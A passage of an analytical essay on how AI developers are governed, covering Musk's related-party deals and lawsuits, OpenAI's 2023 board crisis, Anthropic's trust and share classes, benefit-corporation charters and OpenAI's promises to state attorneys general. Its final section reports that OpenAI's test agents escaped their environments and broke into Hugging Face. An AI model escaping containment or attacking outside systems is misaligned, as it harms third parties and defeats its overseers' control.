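In March 2018, Tesla shareholders approved a plan that gave Musk options on 12% of the company in 12 steps, each tied to targets for Tesla's market value and business performance. The plan won 73% of the votes cast, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission Of Musk's 2018 Equity Award*. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued Musk and the board that June, arguing that Musk had dominated the directors who offered him the plan.

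Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery agreed in January 2024 and rescinded the plan, cancelling it as if Tesla had never granted it. Although Musk owned only 21.9% of Tesla, she found that his "superstar" status and personal ties to directors gave him control over this decision, as Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law At An Inflection Point* explains. Tesla's side therefore had to prove that the plan was fair, and it failed. She also found that Tesla had not told shareholders important facts before they voted.

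On June 13, 2024, Tesla shareholders approved the same pay again and moved the company's legal home to Texas. McCormick still refused to restore the award, ruling that Tesla could not use a new vote to undo the result of a trial.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed her on December 19, 2025. The justices disagreed about whether the directors had done wrong and did not decide that question. They ruled only that canceling the award was the wrong remedy, because Musk had already done six years of work and shareholders could not give back what they had gained from it. The ruling restored Musk's award, which was by then worth more than $100 billion. The court awarded Tornetta $1 in damages and cut his lawyers' fee from $345 million to about $54.5 million.

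Tesla granted Musk an interim award in August 2025. He gave it up in April 2026 because his earlier award was back in force, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role*.

The Tornetta lawsuit made Musk and the directors answer questions under oath, and McCormick's 200-page opinion described in detail how the board had negotiated with him. The suit's main consequence did not last, however. Tesla has since adopted its own 3% ownership rule, so a holder of nine shares could not bring the case today.

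### How a leader can gain from both sides of a deal

Self-dealing means making a deal with oneself, as when a chief executive has one of his companies buy something from another. It is most tempting when he owns a larger share of one company than of the other. Musk owns about 20% of Tesla and 48% of SpaceX, counting SpaceX shares he has yet to earn. If Tesla overpaid SpaceX by $1 billion, his Tesla shares would lose $200 million in value and his SpaceX shares would gain $480 million, leaving him $280 million richer. Tesla's other shareholders would lose $800 million.

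A deal between two companies under one leader can benefit both. To separate good deals from bad, Delaware law requires a controlling shareholder to prove that the process and price were fair. Since 2025, controlling shareholders have usually been able to avoid this test if independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders approve the deal. Texas law may be less strict. *No Votes, No Sales, No Suits*, a legal commentary on SpaceX's listing, suggests that if judges interpret Texas law as they do Nevada's, a conflict of interest alone will not be grounds for a lawsuit, even if no independent body has approved the deal.

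Musk has faced such a suit before, over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity for $2.6 billion in shares. He chaired SolarCity and was its largest shareholder. Tesla's other directors settled with shareholders for $60 million, but Musk went to trial and won because the court found the deal fair.

In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had told the chipmaker to send X and xAI thousands of AI processors reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He seems to have given the instruction himself, with no known board vote and no published estimate of what the transfer was worth. Even if his explanation is correct, AI chips were scarce at the time, and a director acting only for Tesla might have asked xAI to pay for Tesla's place in the queue. Tesla shareholders have sued over the broader claim that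 he diverted the company's resources.

In March 2025, xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in a deal worth $33 billion, according to CNA's *Musk suggests Tesla investor vote on xAI investment, rules out merger*. Musk had bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022. He controlled both xAI and X and announced the price himself, and Reuters reported at the time that he had not asked xAI's investors to approve the deal. No outside valuation or shareholder suit over the price has come to light. Both companies were private, so their investors were mostly people and firms that had chosen to back Musk.

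**Tesla's investment in xAI.** Musk promised Tesla's shareholders a vote on whether the company should invest in xAI. In November 2025, more shares voted for the idea than against it, but so many abstained that it fell short of a majority. The vote was advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion. Tesla's audit committee is responsible for reviewing deals with related companies, but it has not published its reasoning. Tesla said it invested on the same terms as others in the funding round, which protects shareholders better than a price Musk set alone. No separate suit over the investment is publicly known.

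**SpaceX's purchase of xAI.** Within weeks SpaceX bought xAI, and Tesla's stake became SpaceX shares, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*. Press reports valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. A higher valuation for xAI gave its owners more of the combined company at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders. SpaceX accounted for both this purchase and xAI's earlier purchase of X as deals between companies under common control. Musk had enough votes at SpaceX to approve the deal, so its other shareholders could not have blocked it. No suit over the price is publicly known. However, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's listing documents omitted important details, including the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI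 Omissions* (2026).

### The suits over xAI at Tesla

Shareholders, including a Rhode Island government pension fund and an Ohio union pension fund, filed three derivative lawsuits against Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware in May and June 2024. They alleged that Musk had redirected Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026). The suits also accuse him of taking a corporate opportunity, according to the law firm Fenwick. An executive may not keep for himself a business that rightly belongs to his company, and the shareholders say xAI was such a business. Musk could answer that Tesla makes cars and robots and had no plans for a chatbot. No court has yet decided who is right.

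The last suit was filed on June 13, 2024, a few hours before Tesla's shareholders approved the move to Texas and a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas courts. McCormick reassigned the cases to other judges in 2026 after Musk's side accused her of bias, which she denied. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed them on April 13. She wrote that Tesla's shareholders had chosen Texas for such suits and that she would not "second-guess" them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026).

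Her reasoning respects the shareholders' vote, but it could encourage other companies to move when they expect legal trouble. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* describes how a company that receives a request for damaging documents might change its legal home before anyone sues. Lawrence Hamermesh, a law professor at Widener University, countered that judges can still stop such manoeuvres, and that Tesla moved because Musk was angry about his pay.

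The shareholders appealed in May, and in September they were still asking the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If the shareholders lose, they can try again in Texas, where Tesla might invoke its 3% rule against them.

### The proposed merger of Tesla and SpaceX

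Tesla and SpaceX have each set up a committee of directors to negotiate a merger that may be the largest deal yet between Musk's companies and could create a company worth $3.5 trillion. Musk says he is a "conflicted party" and cannot take part. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on December 3 that the committees were making progress but had not reached agreement, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

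Tesla's shareholders have more protection than SpaceX's. The merger needs the votes of a majority of all Tesla shares, and Musk holds about a fifth of them. At SpaceX, his own votes are enough. He can also remove either of the SpaceX directors negotiating the deal, Roelof Botha and Randy Glein. Texas law lets a company ask a court at the outset to confirm that a committee of negotiating directors is independent, and anyone who later disputes the finding must bring new facts. An early ruling gives both sides certainty, but the court may have to rule before anyone has seen how the directors bargained.

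Fear of lawsuits already seems to influence the talks. Musk said in November that he could not drag shareholders into a bad merger because "I'll obviously get sued". A person familiar with the process told the Financial Times that the directors were being "super careful" because they expected their texts and emails to come out in court, according to Freedom Bunker's *Meet The Five Insiders Negotiating A $3.5 Trillion Tesla-SpaceX Mega-Merger Deal* (2026). Shareholders who say a merger underpaid them can often sue in their own names, so the 3% rule may not stop them, although each SpaceX shareholder would still have to sue alone.

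### Whether these suits protect the public

All these cases are about investors' money. Boeing received the $237.5 million from its directors' insurers, and the families of the 346 dead received none of it. In the hospital example, patients would get nothing from the woman's suit even if she won. A shareholder also has no reason to sue over a model that harms outsiders if the share price is rising.

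The best defense of these lawsuits is that they force companies to disclose documents. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 600,000 pages before they filed their complaint, which gave the public a much fuller picture of what the board had discussed and when. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and to create an ombudsman for staff concerns. Those changes could protect passengers as well as shareholders. Musk's own suit against OpenAI has likewise made many of that company's early emails public.

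But Delaware narrowed shareholders' rights to inspect such material in 2025. In June 2026 its Supreme Court let The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, withhold directors' emails from a shareholder investigating its move to Nevada, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*. Emails can still emerge once a judge lets a lawsuit proceed, but few suits against SpaceX's directors are likely to get that far, and arbitration is usually private. If xAI's board ignored a warning, the proof would more likely come from a whistleblower, a regulator, or a hospital that sued for its own losses. SpaceX's bylaws bind only its shareholders, so a hospital could sue in an ordinary court and ask for a jury.

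## Boards and trusts with the power to dismiss a leader

A board can dismiss a chief executive even the day before a model is released, whereas a shareholder's lawsuit usually begins after the model has caused harm. The charter and bylaws give directors the legal power to do this, but directors also need enough staff, investors, suppliers and customers to keep working with the company under someone else. OpenAI's directors lacked that support when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and they agreed to reinstate him within five days.

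### OpenAI, November 17 to 21, 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and Sam Altman. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had not replaced them. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the outside directors could not do it without Sutskever.

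On Friday, November 17, the four directors fired Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay as president. In a public statement, they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

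On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors began pressing the board to reinstate Altman. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many employees now stood to lose a large payment. Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but no merger followed.

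Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire him, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

By Monday evening more than nine in ten employees had signed a letter that demanded the board's resignation and said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever also said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and only three directors still supported it.

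The two sides announced a settlement late on Tuesday. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman also accepted an outside investigation. The old board therefore won some concessions, but Altman was back on the board by March 2024.

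### The directors' reasons

Toner gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board over a research paper she had co-written. Taylor, speaking for the new board, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject and pointed to the outside investigation.

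In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Press reports in 2023 had instead speculated that an alarming research breakthrough set off the dismissal. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions go away.

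The testimony also shows that little preparation went into the dismissal. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, who by that Sunday was working to bring Altman back, and Sutskever had relied on her for claims he had not checked with others. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

This is one participant's memory from two years later, when he ran a competing company. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the trial did not settle who had been right in 2023.

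OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

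Toner's account and WilmerHale's could both be true. A director can stop trusting a chief executive who misinforms her about safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But OpenAI has never published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the investigators examined what Altman had told the board about safety. The new OpenAI directors who commissioned the report also owed their seats to the settlement with Altman.

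### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors, so it could replace a board that refused to act against Altman. But as of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board and would have had to dismiss themselves. Altman is on both boards. Directors who have already approved a release for the company are unlikely to overrule that decision at the Foundation.

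The exception has been Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, this committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement explicitly covers releases, but the committee's power over models that are still in training or used only by OpenAI's staff is less clear.

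In the hospital example, the committee could stop the Thursday release if it heard of the tester's finding in time. This power is easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, whose loss might lead seven hundred employees to threaten to resign. Few would do that over a three-week delay.

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a model in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training that year, but there is no public report that the committee ordered the pause. The committee may have changed decisions in private, and executives may have held models back because they expected it to object, but outsiders would not see either.

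The agreement may not last. In June 2026 a critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it. He said Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to fill a gap in the law. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the public benefit form allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to the public. The trust is meant to supply that accountability. It works in three steps:

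1. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.
2. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them.
3. The board supervises the chief executive and can dismiss him by majority vote.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

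Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the trustees were meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of the four trustees built their reputation in AI safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers and mainly need to judge people, so this gap may matter less than it seems. But they would have to recognise a bad safety decision before they could replace the directors who allowed it.

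When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the trust neither directs daily business nor sets strategy in the board's place. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), says the trust does get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. That gives the trustees time to press their directors to object.

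The trust lacked a board majority for much of 2026. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7, as loops points out. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with Dario Amodei entitled to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but perhaps not in a vote on delaying a model. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

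Five classes of share now divide the votes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Ordinary matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
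| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the board |

Ordinary matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, although some decisions need more than a majority. If they cannot agree, the Class F vote is generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The holdings listed in Financial Express for the seven founders total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away nearly all of these shares and still keep their 50.1% of the vote.

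The trust can have Amodei dismissed without any founder's consent. This takes the votes of all four directors it appoints, or of three of them and one other director. If one of its appointees refuses, the trustees can replace that person and try again. Nobody at SpaceX has comparable power over Musk.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Trustees who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes with nobody to correct them, so Anthropic gave its stockholders a way to act without them. The company's outside lawyers described the original terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees and stockholders could amend the trust together, as could the trustees and directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, which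 the lawyers called a "failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

Critics thought the failsafe might undermine the trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the prospectus, argues that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The size of the supermajority was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether two or three large investors could reach it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a harsher critique, claims that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

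In October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the still-unpublished trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might require the trust to appoint particular directors. loops called on Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought the listing might force it to.

The prospectus has changed whom the trustees need to worry about. Before the listing, the obvious danger was that large investors would end the trust because it cost them money. Amazon and Google now hold mainly non-voting shares, and public investors cannot win an ordinary vote against the founders. But on thezvi's reading, the founders (the chief executive and his six closest colleagues) can overrule the trust if they vote with the employees who work for them. Employees would vote through their Class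 E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' Class F share without payment. The Class E shares end at the same time, but the trust keeps its seats. The trust will therefore have more power after the present leaders have gone than it has while Amodei runs the company.

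Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters reported on these plans, so its reply to the critics has to come from its own documents. It told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard, and that directors would remain bound by the company's public purpose even if someone else obtained the trust's share. It also acknowledged that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

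The case for flexibility is fair, because a permanent body that nobody can overrule may be as dangerous as a chief executive nobody can dismiss. But founders and staff would be most tempted to overrule the trustees during a dispute over a costly safety decision, which is when the trust is supposed to matter. Delaying any override for six months would keep the failsafe and still let the trustees prevail in a dispute over a particular release.

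### When a dismissal lasts

After OpenAI's crisis, many people argued that a board can remove a leader only if staff, funders and customers will accept it. Two older cases suggest this is partly right. In June 2017 five large investors demanded the resignation of Travis Kalanick, the founder and chief executive of Uber. He resigned, although he and his allies held most of the votes. More than 1,000 employees petitioned for his return, but he did not get his job back. In September 2019 Adam Neumann, who controlled the votes at the office-rental company WeWork, gave up the chief executive's post after investors, whose money the company badly needed, balked at its planned listing.

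The people who wanted the leader out at Uber and WeWork succeeded without the legal power to dismiss him, while OpenAI's directors had that power and failed. The outcome seems to depend on who can quickly withhold something the company cannot do without. Uber and WeWork needed investors' confidence. OpenAI needed its researchers, who were hard to replace and had somewhere to go, whereas no rival was offering to hire all of Uber's petitioners together.

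A better-prepared board might still have upheld its dismissal of Altman in 2023. It could have commissioned the inquiry first, warned Microsoft, found a successor who wanted the job, and given employees its reasons the day it dismissed him. None of this would have saved the share sale, and Altman might have learned of the plan and stopped it. But the employees were asked to accept a large financial loss for a decision that nobody would explain, so their refusal doesn't show that they would have refused in every case.

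Anthropic differs from the OpenAI of 2023 in ways that help its trustees. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures quoted by thezvi, so investors could not make it run out of money within a week by withholding funds. Its trustees also have no Anthropic shares to lose. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and most of those contracts cannot be cancelled, so a new chief executive would have to keep customers paying from the first day.

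Staff opposition to a dismissal is the harder problem. Suppose the trustees learn that Amodei has approved a release over his testers' written objections. They ask the four directors they elected to delay it. Two refuse, so the trustees replace them, and the new group of four votes to dismiss him. The other founders take his side, and most of the company's 5,300 or so employees sign a petition. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave, but if thezvi is right about the override, Anthropic's could join the founders in overruling the trustees by vote, without resigning.

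Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated concern for safety, and might support trustees who dismissed a leader if the trustees could show them the testers' report. But many also own valuable stock and trust the founders more than four outsiders they have never met. The trustees could best prepare by explaining in advance what conduct would lead them to replace directors, so that employees could judge a dismissal against a standard they already knew.

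The power to remove a chief executive can also change his behavior without anyone using it, if he fears it. But he will fear it only if he thinks the directors would use it and keep their own seats. Toner and McCauley lost their seats within five days of voting to remove Altman, and directors of AI companies have since had reason to think the same could happen to them.

### A leader with allies in government

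No government is known to have taken sides when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. If the board dismissed him today, it would be removing one of President Trump's partners in the Stargate announcement. Officials who liked working with him could ask the directors to reconsider, and the directors would have to weigh the possible consequences of refusing.

The government can withhold contracts, export licences and data centre permits from an AI developer. At a company that does classified work, the most senior manager normally also needs a security clearance. If the board replaced a politically connected leader with someone who lacked one, it would have to wait for officials to approve her while the dismissed leader lobbied those officials' superiors. That prospect could put pressure on the board even if nobody made a threat.

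A president can intervene directly in a company's choice of leader. In August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Intel's board stood by Tan, who met Trump within days and won his praise. Later that month, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. Tan kept his job, but much of the outcome depended on whether he could win Trump over. There is no public evidence that Trump has put similar pressure on the board of an AI developer.

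Political hostility toward a leader creates a different problem for directors. Because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, some officials might welcome Amodei's departure. If the trustees acted against him for a sound safety reason, employees could suspect them of giving in to Washington and might rally to him. Trustees who had once worked in government would find that suspicion harder to answer, even if they were independent.

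SpaceX's directors have no legal power to dismiss Musk, so only pressure like that on Kalanick and Neumann could force him out. It would have to come from someone whose money or business SpaceX could not quickly replace. The US government is one of the few possible sources, and Musk helped fund the campaigns that elected its current leaders.

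## Public-benefit missions written into company charters

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each written a public mission into a charter, though xAI deleted its mission after about thirteen months. A mission clause binds directors no matter who leads the company, so in principle it could help even where nobody can dismiss the chief executive. But only insiders, mainly shareholders, can enforce the clause, and shareholders can also vote to remove it.

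### What the status changes

Directors of an ordinary company can delay a product for safety reasons if they believe the delay serves shareholders in the long run, and judges rarely question that belief. Directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to justify the delay by its effect on profit. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

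Being a public benefit corporation matters most when someone wants to buy the company. Suppose one bidder offers $50 billion in cash for an AI developer and plans to dismiss its safety testers, while another offers $45 billion and would keep them. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company would usually have to take the higher price, but directors of a public benefit corporation could take the lower one. Shareholders who sued over the $5 billion difference would probably lose.

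The law allows but does not require that choice. Directors meet their duty to balance if they inform themselves, have no personal stake, and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. In the hospital example, the board could decide that the model's medical uses outweigh the risk of an attack and release it on Thursday as planned.

| | Delaware public benefit corporation | Nevada benefit corporation |
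|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits that the charter names | A positive impact on society and the environment as a whole |
| What directors must do | Balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns and other people's interests | Consider the effects on shareholders, staff, customers, the community and the environment |
| Reporting | To shareholders, at least every two years | To the public, every year, using an outside standard |
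| Who can sue over the mission | Holders of 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, of $2 million in stock if that is less | The company, its shareholders and directors, and anyone else its charter names |

Delaware's ownership threshold for shareholder suits is low for a large listed company. At Anthropic, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could sue together. At OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, shareholders would need a combined 2% of the company, and few investors own that much.

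A patient harmed in the hospital attack could not bring such a suit in either state. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. She could sue the developer for negligence, but she could do that even if it had no mission. Delaware's rule is sensible because otherwise anyone could sue a company whose mission is to benefit humanity, and a rival could recruit someone to sue and delay every release. But it leaves enforcement to shareholders, who mostly invested to make money. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no Delaware public benefit corporation has ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, and legal scholars cannot find any case in which someone tried to enforce one.

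### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023, and it became a benefit corporation in April. Its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The phrase mentions neither AI nor safety and could apply to a company in any industry. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outside assessment each year and publish a report on its public impact.

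By May 9, 2024, xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes a CNBC investigation, says that the company never delivered the required annual reports. It could have owed only one or two, because it held the status so briefly. xAI is not known to have explained publicly why it dropped the status.

For more than a year, hardly anyone outside xAI seems to have noticed that it had dropped its public-benefit status. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI developers that had become public benefit corporations. That same month, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called it "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk". CNBC concluded that Toberoff appeared not to know of the change. He may have reused an old description, but either way, the mission had so little effect on xAI's affairs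 that its removal was easy to miss.

A month after dropping its public-benefit status, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. CNBC reported that the pollution controls xAI and its supplier had promised were still not in place a year later. The timing does not show that xAI dropped its mission to install the turbines. The mission would not have stopped them, and Nevada law gave the data centre's neighbours no right to enforce it. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, relied instead on the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets members of the public sue polluters.

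### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept and gave up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their investment. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In 2024 OpenAI planned to remove the for-profit business from the nonprofit's control. Charities and former employees petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, to block the plan.

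In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both have an interest in claiming credit, and Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of outsiders with legal power changing how an AI developer governs itself.

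OpenAI's conversion took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power over the company's board through Class N shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most new classes of shares that can vote for directors.

The Foundation gave up direct management of the business. Obsolete describes the Foundation's new role as that of a shareholder who can hire and fire. In return for the profits above the caps, the Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its stake has since fallen to about 22.5%.

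Whether that was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much money AI eventually makes. Under the old rules, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the investor keeps it all. If OpenAI's profits never reach the caps, the nonprofit is better off with its shares.

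### The promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI made its promises to California in a signed memorandum, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published. These matter most for safety decisions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area, besides its power to halt releases.
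- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The company reports publicly on its mission each year, and its senior managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The Foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California.

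The rule about ignoring shareholders' returns is much stricter than Delaware's statute, which only requires directors to balance those returns against other interests. Delaware made similar commitments a condition of not objecting to the conversion.

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. California's authority over a Delaware nonprofit had been in question. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity, published a petition arguing that the attorney general could protect assets that OpenAI had built up in California. In a letter defending its plans, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it complied with the law but did not respond in detail to the arguments about his authority. By signing the memorandum, OpenAI accepted the court's jurisdiction over the promises in it.

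However, the memorandum sets no penalties, and its notice requirement does not give Bonta a veto. The Foundation's directors could still decide to give up their Class N shares, and Bonta would then have three weeks to persuade a judge to stop them.

Delaware's power over OpenAI comes mainly from charity law. The state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. No official has that role at Anthropic, because a public benefit corporation is a business and its mission does not make its assets charitable. OpenAI is the only one of these developers that a public official can sue over its mission. But both attorneys general are elected, and a successor may care less about the promises than the official who negotiated them.

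### Whether the states used the promises in 2026

California and Delaware began investigating OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

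On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it tests its models, not over its corporate structure. Bonta alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions no claim that OpenAI broke the memorandum. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

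Bonta may have avoided the memorandum because it would have been a weaker basis for a suit. It sets out who has authority over safety but hardly covers how securely OpenAI must test a model, so the company could have kept every promise in it and still let the agents escape. In the suit, Bonta seeks remedies the memorandum lacks: an order to improve monitoring and secure the testing environments, the surrender of profits from risky practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, a figure reported in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The order would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties. If a judge treated each of the 80 known incidents Bonta counts as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled.

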